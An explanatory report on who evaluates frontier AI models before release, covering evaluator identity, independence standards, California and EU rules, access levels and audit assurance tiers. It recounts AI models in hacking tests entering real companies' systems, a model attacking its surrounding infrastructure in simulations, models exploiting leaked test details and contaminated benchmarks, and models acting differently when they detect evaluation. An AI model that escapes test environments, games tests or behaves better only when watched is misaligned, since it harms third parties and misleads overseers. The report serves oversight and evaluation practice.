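# Third-party evaluators of AI models before release: identity, independence, and the consequences of a failed score

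## Who tests an AI model before release, and why outsiders are asked

A pre-release evaluation tests an AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before users can access the model. Developers run most of these tests themselves but let outside organisations run some, including non-profit research groups, security companies and government institutes. A third-party evaluator is an organisation that tests a model but is neither its developer nor its customer. Its findings may influence whether the model is released, but the developer makes the decision. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law in autumn 2026 required developers to involve outside evaluators.

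### From finished training to release

Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that a developer usually tests a model, fixes the problems it finds, tests again and then decides whether to release it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the testing into two stages. In a capability assessment, the developer checks whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as substantial help with biological weapons. If it has, the developer carries out a mitigation assessment to judge whether its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, went through both assessments.

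OpenAI first tested GPT-6 Astra internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. OpenAI then introduced "blocking" alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Versions of Astra had to go through these tests and then a period of restricted use before staff at large could use them as coding agents. OpenAI itself set these requirements and decided which versions met them.

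OpenAI also measured how dangerous Astra could be. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that some of these had appeared in the model's training data, so it built a second set from 20 newer ones. While working on them, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts then had the model attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced OpenAI's own conclusion that the model was Critical.

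Outside evaluators tested pre-release versions of the model. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, examined its knowledge of biology, and the security company Irregular tested its hacking ability. Gray Swan, which sells attack-testing tools, worked with OpenAI on resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and documents. The UK government's AI Security Institute examined how well an overseer could follow the model's reasoning. At this step, the evaluator decides how to test and what to conclude, within the time and access the developer grants.

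OpenAI again handled the mitigation and retesting. It delayed parts of the development and release, trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, and added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions. In new tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident. With production safeguards off, Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to warn that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

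A new round of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break a model's safeguards) was still running on 1 September, when OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release under its own framework. The company limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It presented the release as its own judgement ("we believe") and named no officer or committee behind it and no outside party with a vote. American government advice also leaves the decision to the developer. Three US agencies published voluntary practices for AI incidents in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these advise developers to use independent external auditors, while the organisation's own leadership decides when to start or resume work.

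### Kinds of assessment

Older industries sort assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product, as OpenAI did with ExploitBench. In a second-party assessment, a customer checks it, as a hospital might by trying a model on its own discharge letters before paying for a licence. SecureBio's work on Astra was third-party, because SecureBio had neither built the model nor planned to buy it. A third party can still depend on the developer in other ways.

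An evaluation examines a model. SecureBio, for example, asked Astra virology questions and counted the correct answers. An audit examines an organisation's claims and practices. OpenAI states that it encrypts stored versions of Astra, so an auditor would ask to see the encryption working and the list of people who hold the keys. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to look at the whole company, because a model used only inside the company can still do harm and a good result for one component can give a false impression of the rest. ("Frontier" means the most capable models of the day.) They propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice, and at AAL-2 the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. At the top level an auditor could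 rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues consider the upper two levels infeasible for now.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that a product, process or management system meets stated requirements, for example that a kettle meets an electrical safety standard. Accreditation is formal recognition that a certification body is itself competent and impartial. In the United Kingdom, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service examines certification bodies and grants this recognition. Frontier AI has little of either. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* judged the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe. The Frontier Model Forum describes accreditation standards for assessors as still at an early stage, and Brundage and colleagues list an accreditation programme among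 the things yet to be set up. For now, an organisation needs no recognised qualification to call itself an AI evaluator.

A management-system standard is a set of requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The best-known example is ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 42001 follows the same pattern for AI. An organisation that follows such a standard adopts a policy, names the people responsible, assesses its risks, keeps records, audits itself at intervals and corrects problems. Because the same text has to fit organisations with very different products, such as a bank and a start-up, it contains no test questions and no pass mark for a model. A developer can therefore satisfy an auditor, hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 and still build a model that fails an evaluation. The standard then covers how the developer handles the failure.

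### Why outsiders test at all

A developer that tests its own model benefits from a good result. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration argued in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would, and that independent checks have proved necessary in other fields. One of the bodies it consulted called self-certification of software "a clear conflict of interest". Even a developer acting in good faith must decide which tests to run and when a worrying result is a fluke, and a launch date gives it a reason to resolve doubts in favour of release.

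Insiders, however, have the advantage that they can see the training data and the code, and can test while there is still time to change the model. NTIA also recorded a worry that firms would examine themselves less thoroughly if they had to publish the results. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing remained inside the companies in November 2026. The Frontier Model Forum holds that outside assessment complements internal work and cannot replace it. The Forum's members are the firms being assessed, so this view is to be expected, but insiders' greater access is a good argument for it. The Forum assigns three functions to third parties.

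*Confirmation* is a check on the developer's own assessment. The outsider may rerun the developer's tests, or review their design and ask, for example, whether a quiz on pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. It may also check the reasoning that leads from the results to the claim of safety. The Astra results include something close to a rerun. On SecureBio's set of virology questions, where human experts averaged 22.1%, OpenAI reported a score of 55.78% and SecureBio reported 57.8%. The agreement is reassuring, though not exact, because SecureBio excluded refused questions, while OpenAI counted them as failures.

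*Robustness* means that the outsider brings its own methods. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, has its own tasks for measuring how much AI research a model can carry out unaided. Apollo Research specialises in testing for scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. Adversarial testers act as attackers and try to break the safeguards. A conclusion that two teams reach by different methods deserves more trust than either team's result alone. The Forum concedes, however, that outsiders' methods vary in quality and that few people have all the necessary skills.

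In *supplementation*, an outsider provides expertise the developer lacks, as when OpenAI worked with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific to write a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge. This can make the developer's tests much better, but the outsider is not checking anybody's claim. A launch announcement that mentions work with external experts could be referring to any of the three functions, and only confirmation and robustness answer the worry about self-grading. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* raises the further worry that a badly built system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

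### The evaluators of late 2026, and what they cannot tell

Only a few dozen organisations worldwide do third-party evaluation, Andrew Freedman told NPR. He heads Fathom, a non-profit that promotes legislation on independent verification. Non-profits such as METR, SecureBio and Transluce do much of the best-known work. Commercial evaluators include Irregular, Gray Swan and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

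In November 2026, partly to meet its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord, OpenAI signed agreements with four groups to act as embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with continuing access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each group's role. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so its work supplements OpenAI's own more than it checks it.

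Government institutes can draw on secret information about threats that private testers lack. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute described testing models in stages. Automated question sets and simulated hacking tasks take a few days. If a result is worrying, testers spend one or two weeks examining the model more closely by hand. A large jump in ability leads to several weeks of expert red-teaming, sometimes with trials of whether people perform a task better with the model than without it. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI),worked with the company Scale AI to produce DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 models and found that they often recognised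 that a question had both kinds of use and answered it anyway. The partners keep the questions private because models learn tests that circulate widely.

The White House has also finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities, as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August. A month later, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the government had not published the framework.

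Evaluators acknowledge that a score can prove little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the problem grows when testers evaluate systems of several agents instead of a single model, because each addition brings new sources of variation. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better as a result. Mallen nevertheless sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal, a conclusion he could not draw without evaluations.

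Scores can be too low or too high. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound because better prompting or longer runs might raise them. Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, inflates scores. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, but recalled a different published flaw and broke in through that. In a protein test that OpenAI has since retired, testers had left a variable in the environment, and early versions of the model worked out from its name that each problem had a single right answer.

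Short testing periods make these problems worse. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test Astra and got four. According to a disclosure standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The UK institute did not finish testing how well an overseer could monitor Astra when the model acts as an agent, and it noted that limited time had made its other tests less thorough.

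Even a sound test result does not compel anyone to act. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, identified 179 findings of significant risk in 449 outside evaluation reports. For 154 of them, it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company that was linked to the finding. Some companies may have fixed problems without announcing it, which the count would miss, but outsiders could not tell those cases from neglect. The value of a pre-release test therefore depends on whose score should be believed and what must happen when the score is bad.

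## Identifying the evaluator: who did the work, for whom, and on which model

Readers need to know who produced a score, who asked for it and which model it describes before they can decide whether to believe it. Here, an evaluator's identity means facts a reader can check: the legal entity, its owners, the client, the person who authorised the report, any subcontractors and the exact version of the model.

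The legal entity is the organisation that signs the contract and answers for the work in court. Naming it prevents confusion between similar brands and makes it harder for a firm to escape a poor record by changing its name. Irregular, one of the outside testers of GPT-6 Astra, was formerly Pattern Labs, so a search for only the current name could miss earlier work. Griffin and Metz, in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, also name Irregular's founders, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, and Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, which led its $80 million funding round in 2025. Readers can use those names to check whether an investor in the evaluator also owns part of a developer.

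Naming the client stops a developer from presenting a test it commissioned as unsolicited research. The person who authorises the report confirms that the figures are the organisation's finding, not an early draft, and cannot easily disown them later. Listing subcontractors prevents readers from crediting a respected organisation with work that others did. If an AI model graded the answers, the list should include that model too. The version of the tested model matters because a developer could have a cautious version tested and then release a different one under the same name.

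### What a testing laboratory puts in its report

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that measure lead in drinking water. Its 2017 edition lists what a test report must contain unless the laboratory has a valid reason to leave something out. The report gives the laboratory's name and address, the place where it did the work, and the customer's name and contact details. It identifies the tested item unambiguously, describes the item's condition where that matters, and states the method and any departure from it. It also includes the dates of testing and issue, and a unique identifier that links its parts so that nobody can present one favourable page as the whole report.

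The laboratory must also identify the person who authorised the report, mark any results that came from an outside provider, and state that the results relate only to the items tested. It must label any information the customer supplied, and add a disclaimer if an error in that information could invalidate the results. The report does not have to name the laboratory's owners, so readers may have to look that up elsewhere. The standard covers pressure from owners and customers in separate requirements on impartiality.

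An AI evaluator can easily supply most of this. SecureBio, for example, could print its address, its client, its testing dates and the name of the person who approved the figures. However, the standard is written for reports delivered to the customer, and the public often learns of an AI evaluation from the developer's system card, where the developer chooses which details to repeat.

Identifying which model was tested is much harder. A laboratory can number a bottle of water and keep some of the sample for a second test. An outside evaluator usually reaches a model through an interface, sending text to the developer's servers and receiving text back. The developer can replace the model, rewrite its standing instructions or switch on a filter without changing the name the evaluator sees. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* warns that a system that passed last month may behave differently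 today.

A cryptographic hash can identify the version of a model that was tested. It is a short code computed from the model's stored parameters, and it changes if any of them changes. An evaluator that does not hold the parameters cannot compute the hash, so it has to repeat the one the developer supplies, which under ISO/IEC 17025 it would label as the customer's information. The evaluator can also ask the model the same questions at the beginning and end of the testing period to check for changes. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, this would reveal a large change but could miss a small one.

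Identifying the model in an evaluation requires describing how it was set up as well as naming it. In the hacking tests that Anthropic reviewed in July 2026, the models had their usual safety training but ran without the monitoring and misuse filters that protect the public versions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One was Claude Opus 4.7, tested in a form that ordinary customers could not use. Another was an "internal research test model" with no public name, which outsiders cannot match to any product. A usable description would cover the version, the standing instructions, the tools the model could use, and which safeguards were on. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that "a clean description of the target of evaluation is noticeably absent" from current practice.

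Even where the work was done can be unclear. For Anthropic's tests, Irregular built the simulated network, while Anthropic supplied the model and its instructions. Irregular could be seen as the laboratory, or Anthropic could be seen as testing its own product with hired equipment, which would make this a first-party assessment. A report under ISO/IEC 17025 would have to identify the laboratory, and the two companies would then have known which of them was responsible for checking the network.

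### The Irregular cases

Knowing who an evaluator is does not establish its competence, which is the ability to carry out a test correctly and safely. A report can name everyone involved and still come from an evaluator that made a serious mistake. Irregular, for example, was a well-known company with some of the largest developers as clients, but in 2026, models taking part in its exercises entered the systems of real companies.

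The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find information hidden on a simulated network. The network should have been isolated from the internet, but it was connected. Anthropic searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which its models had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed them until the review in July.

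The companies agree that the internet connection was unintended, but they assign responsibility for it differently. Anthropic attributed it to "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". It said that both sides could have checked the connections and read the logs more thoroughly, and that it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Griffin and Metz reported that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said Meta had learned of its case from Irregular. OpenAI also attributed its case to a misconfigured testing environment at Irregular. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during an Irregular test in May, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026).

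Irregular described the problem in the Meta case as the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and denied that a model had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed test environment), according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026). In its own review, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular acknowledged that internet access "was unintentionally made available" and said it had since corrected the fault. One of its fictional targets shared a name with a real company. Irregular normally checks for this and blamed the lapse on "human oversight", according to CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*. Irregular also argued that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet.

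The developers named their contractor, which did not prevent these failures but let outsiders see that incidents at competing companies had a common source. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) could therefore draw attention to the one start-up on which several leading developers relied. If each developer had mentioned only "an external partner", the incidents would have looked unrelated.

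Outside experts found Irregular's review hard to check. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that the review gave no dates for the corrective measures and named nobody responsible for them. The review also gave no total number of incidents. Irregular said the cases were not materially separate because they arose from a single test scenario. Woodward objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

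The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar failure in the same period, in tests where it deliberately allowed internet access. CyberScoop reported that the institute conceded its own design choices had "to some degree" enabled the models' behaviour. The institute named the models, gave the number and times of the incidents and promised an independent review, all of which The Record found missing from Irregular's account. Neither organisation signed its blog post with an individual's name. The institute's account was more useful because it gave outsiders specific claims to check.

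### Registers, licences and accreditation

Most clients cannot judge an evaluator's competence. Shea Brown, who runs the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate", because an impressive professional profile does not show whether someone has ever done the work. Large companies therefore call one of a handful of familiar names. Brown would build an accreditation system before any other part of the profession's infrastructure. His firm would probably gain from one, and Fathom sponsored one of the California laws described below. However, the Irregular cases support the point that a familiar name is weak evidence of competence.

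Other professions use several kinds of official recognition. A register records who offers a service and how to reach them. A licence is permission to practise, usually granted after an examination, and the issuing authority can revoke it. California's Board of Accountancy, for example, licenses accountants. Accreditation involves closer scrutiny of the work itself. Before accrediting a laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025, assessors examine its staff, equipment and methods and watch it carry out tests. An assessor visiting Irregular could have asked how the company confirmed that a simulated network was isolated. That would have made finding the fault more likely but not certain, since accredited laboratories also make mistakes.

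California enacted two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. An audit of a developer's legally required safety procedures could fall within the definition. A test of how much virology a model knows, like SecureBio's, probably would not, unless it were part of such an audit.

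To register under AB 1405, an auditor gives its business name and contact details, the California laws it audits against, any accreditations it holds, and a description of its services and its standard procedure, from which it may remove trade secrets. It does not have to list its owners, clients or staff. The agency publishes the information with a notice that registration is not a state endorsement. Like a licensing law, AB 1405 bars unregistered auditors from the work, but no examiner tests an applicant's competence before registration. Instead, the auditor must assign people who together have the necessary skills, and members of the public can report misconduct. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to correct the problem.

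The law also sets requirements for the audit report, some of which resemble those of ISO/IEC 17025. The auditor must report the scope, the results, the evidence for them and anything it could not examine, and must sign and date a statement that it followed the law. It keeps the supporting records for at least ten years. However, the report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require it to be published or to identify the exact model version. Because the law defines auditors to include partnerships and corporations, the signature may not identify the individual who approved the work.

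SB 813 deals more directly with competence. It creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish the application requirements and the criteria for designation by 1 January 2028. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an applicant submits its qualifications and proposed tests and methods, and the agency considers whether the applicant's staff have enough technical expertise. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of "lapses in cybersecurity". A designated organisation that repeated Irregular's mistake could therefore put its status at risk.

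California State Senate material from the bill's author describes SB 813 as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations" and says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law creates a category of evaluators but expressly does not require any developer to hire one before building or releasing a model. Its minimum criteria refer to a system or model "in operation", so it is somewhat unclear how they will apply to testing before release. Until the criteria appear, a designation cannot help anyone choose an evaluator.

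### Naming individual experts

Recognising an organisation doesn't settle whether readers should know which people did the work. Forum AI, a company that evaluates how models handle politics and breaking news, uses no anonymous raters. Its *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* argues that experts who have spent decades building a public reputation are harder to pressure or capture, because they would lose that reputation if they gave in. Naming raters also lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest, such as a rater who used to work for the developer, and check whether someone who judges answers on nuclear diplomacy knows the subject.

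Forum AI is describing its own selling point and offers no comparison with anonymous panels. But a well-known expert may hesitate to publish a finding that would upset future clients or colleagues. Fame is also a poor measure of some skills, since the person best able to confirm that a test network is isolated may be an engineer little known outside the company.

The argument for withholding evaluators' names is that publishing them can put people at risk. An evaluator who reports that a popular model is dangerous or politically biased may face harassment from its supporters. Someone who tests whether models can help build biological weapons has knowledge that criminals and foreign intelligence services might want, and they could find that person through a published name. Some government testers work with secret information and may not be free to identify themselves. These risks vary greatly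 by field, so a biosecurity laboratory has good reason to withhold the names of its junior staff, but there is little reason to withhold the name of whoever approved a test of a model's arithmetic.

ISO/IEC 17025 requires a report to name the person who authorises it, but not everyone who worked on it. That person can be a senior figure who has accepted a public role, while the organisation describes the rest of the team by their qualifications and relevant interests. Readers then have someone to hold responsible, although they must take the description of the team on trust.

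Where even one public name would be dangerous, the evaluator could give the names to a regulator alone. An official could then check qualifications and former employers, and see whether anyone had assessed a model they helped to build. The regulator would need a right to the information and staff to examine it, which California's new laws provide only in part. Under AB 1405, auditors do not submit staff names when they register, though the agency may obtain the information it needs to investigate a complaint. Under SB 813, a designated organisation may remove details from its annual report to protect public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the removal and keep the full text for five years, but it sends the agency the redacted report. The agency would therefore need a separate right to inspect the full text to see what was removed.

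## Independence from the developer

An evaluator can disclose its name, client and methods and still be under the developer's control. It is independent to the extent that the developer does not control its organisation, money, methods or findings. It can be independent in some of these respects but not others, so a charity that no developer owns may still let a developer edit its report.

### Four questions about control

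*Organisational independence* depends on who owns or governs the evaluator. A testing team inside OpenAI does not have it, because OpenAI hires, promotes and dismisses the team's members. An outside company may also lack it if a developer holds a large share of the company or appoints one of its directors. An evaluator's independence can change over time. According to the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the technology news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its new embedded evaluators, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had turned it down. A sale would have made Goodfire an in-house team, even if its people and methods had stayed the same.

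An evaluator is financially independent if it could survive losing the developer as a client. If it would have to dismiss half its staff, it has a strong reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators rely on developers' goodwill for access, and only sometimes for funding. An unpaid evaluator known for its early access to new models could lose its standing if developers stopped granting it.

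*Methodological independence* depends on who chooses the tests. OpenAI describes its independent lab work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods. The developer can still choose what those teams examine. In METR's new assessment, OpenAI selected a single training run, and METR will set its own priorities within it. METR could search that run thoroughly and still miss a problem in another one. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge.

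*Editorial independence* depends on who can alter or block the report. Letting the developer correct factual errors does little harm and may help, for instance if the evaluator has misunderstood which safeguards were on. Letting the developer delete unwelcome findings would defeat the purpose of the test. Whether it should be able to delay publication is harder to judge. Constantin (2026) reported in September, in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, that OpenAI wants outside assessors to allow time to fix findings before publishing them. This is sensible for a security flaw, which early publication would reveal to attackers. Without a deadline, however, a developer could postpone an embarrassing report until interest in the model had faded.

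### Separation in older industries

Conformity assessment, the general name for testing, inspection and certification, has long had to deal with inspectors who have varying degrees of independence from what they inspect. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies such as those that examine lifts or boilers, divides these bodies into three types by their independence.

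A type A body is a third party. It may not design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, and it may not belong to a company that does. The rules also cover indirect links, such as shared owners, shared directors or contracts that could influence the result. A type B body is a separate and identifiable part of an organisation that makes or uses the items, and it inspects only for that organisation. A railway's team of train inspectors could be one. A type C body also belongs to such an organisation but need not be a separate part of it, and it may sell inspections to others. A lift manufacturer could run one, as long as no engineer inspected a lift they had built.

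In its work on GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio resembled a type A body. OpenAI's internal testers could resemble type B if they had their own reporting line, and would be closer to type C if they shared duties with the people who train the models. The types describe separation, not skill, so a type B team may well know the item it inspects better than a type A body does. They also only partly address financial independence, because a type A body may charge the owner of the lift it inspects.

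ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers the bodies that certify management systems, including those that might certify a developer under ISO/IEC 42001. Its 2015 edition treats a certification body's income from its clients as a potential threat to its impartiality. The body must continually identify, record and address such threats. It must also examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its decisions. The standard lists self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation as typical threats. To prevent self-review, a certification body may not sell advice on management systems, and a person who has advised a client should normally not take part in that client's audits for at least two years.

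AI evaluators can also end up judging work they contributed to. Apollo Research will examine whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert human control. It previously worked with OpenAI to stress-test training methods meant to prevent scheming, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not apply to tests of models, and trying to break a method differs from advising on it. Still, if Apollo's earlier results shaped OpenAI's training, Apollo would now be judging the effects of its own work.

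### The European rule on external evaluators

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with systemic risk, to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. Those that sign its safety and security chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in the subject and in model evaluation, handle information securely, and agree to protect commercial secrets.

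The Code allows two exceptions. A provider does not need external evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the full risk assessment. This exception may cover a modest update. A provider may also proceed without external evaluators if it began looking early and could not find anyone suitable, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

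The second exception could be broad, because so few organisations do this work that a provider with high enough requirements might truthfully report that none met them. The European Commission's AI Office, which checks whether providers comply with the Act, is trying to define who counts as a qualified independent evaluator. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. It aims to develop all or part of a system for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence, according to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

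The AI Office wants evaluators to be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". Operational influence could include control over the choice of tests. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office received positive feedback and some concerns, and said its views might change as the field develops. If it adopts a scoring system, a provider will find it harder to claim that no suitable evaluator exists when several have good scores.

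A score can also reflect partial independence, which a simple ban cannot. The Commission bans members of the scientific panel that advises it on these models from working for, or having a contract with, a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. The same rule for evaluators would exclude nearly everyone who tests models before release, because a developer normally grants access under a contract.

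### Why independence needs access

An evaluator can be independent in all four respects and still learn very little. Suppose a university team has its own funding and tests and is free to publish its results. It asks the public version of a model 500 questions about making a toxin, and the model refuses every time. The team cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard is hiding it, so the result doesn't show what the model could reveal if someone later found a way round the safeguard.

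Testing how a model behaves is even harder when the model may recognise the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Removing passages about possibly being in an evaluation raised the model's rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who could only send questions and read answers could not have run this experiment, and would not have known how much the test setting had improved the score.

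The chain of thought does not reveal everything either. Anthropic examined the activations of its model Mythos Preview, which are the numerical states inside a model as it produces an answer. It found signs of unwritten awareness of being tested at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness written in the reasoning. These results support Apollo's request that external evaluators get whatever access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that they do not need it. Apollo is an interested party, since deeper access would help its business.

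*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model, information about it and time to test it. The paper proposes three levels of access because the Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term precisely.

At AL1, the evaluator has black-box access, meaning it can send the model questions and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. It receives little other information. The evaluator can report any dangerous ability it finds, but if it finds none, it can say only that its own questions did not bring one out. Charnock and colleagues consider this level suitable for a minor update or a model that poses little systemic risk.

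AL2 provides grey-box access, a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. The evaluator also receives substantial information, which may include the developer's own test results and details of the safeguards. The evaluator can then aim its tests at likely weaknesses, so a failure to find a dangerous ability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it. This level is meant for models much more capable than their predecessors.

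White-box access (AL3) lets the evaluator examine all of the model's internals and train it further. The evaluator could check whether a little extra training restores an ability that safety training had suppressed, and could draw the most accurate conclusions about risk. Charnock and colleagues would use AL3 when a model's abilities have improved greatly or when the decision to release it depends on the outside evaluator's result.

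Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. This is their own interpretation of the Code, and Apollo's is more demanding. Apollo argues that the state of the art for studying loss of control should already include access to activations and the ability to train the model further. That would move much of AL3 into the state of the art, where Charnock and colleagues place AL2. The o3 and Mythos results support Apollo's view for tests of deception, where a model's awareness of the test can distort its answers. The results matter less for a chemistry quiz, where grey-box access may be enough.

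Giving evaluators access to a model creates risks for the developer. An evaluator who sees enough of the model's output probabilities can work out its size and parts of its design, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how from one to another. A version of the model that never refuses could help a dishonest evaluator carry out a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues believe that developers can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened and reading rooms on the company's premises. Longer testing may also delay the launch. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

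#### From the model to the company

The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues cover the whole company and require auditors to be more independent at higher levels. Many contributors to their paper work for organisations that might do such audits.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What an auditor could miss | Independence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
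| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions and some internal documents | Standard tests showed no dangerous ability, and the documents had no glaring gaps | Abilities that are hard to bring out, differences between documents and practice, and any concealment | Disclosure of conflicts of interest |
| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; grey-box access, records of decisions and incidents, and interviews | The company ran its tests as described and followed its own procedure for a release | Problems in systems outside the sample, hidden training runs and skilled fraud | Accreditation, varied income, published terms and waiting periods between jobs |
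| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring system or the hardware supply | Payment from a source other than the company |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; checks on hardware and unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in encryption | Several separately chosen teams, probably with government involvement |

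The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 is especially important for readers of a system card. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, it repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. This lets it detect carelessness and selective reporting, but it still assumes the company is not deliberately deceiving it.

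Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year if enough was invested in methods and in protecting trade secrets.

### Embedded evaluators

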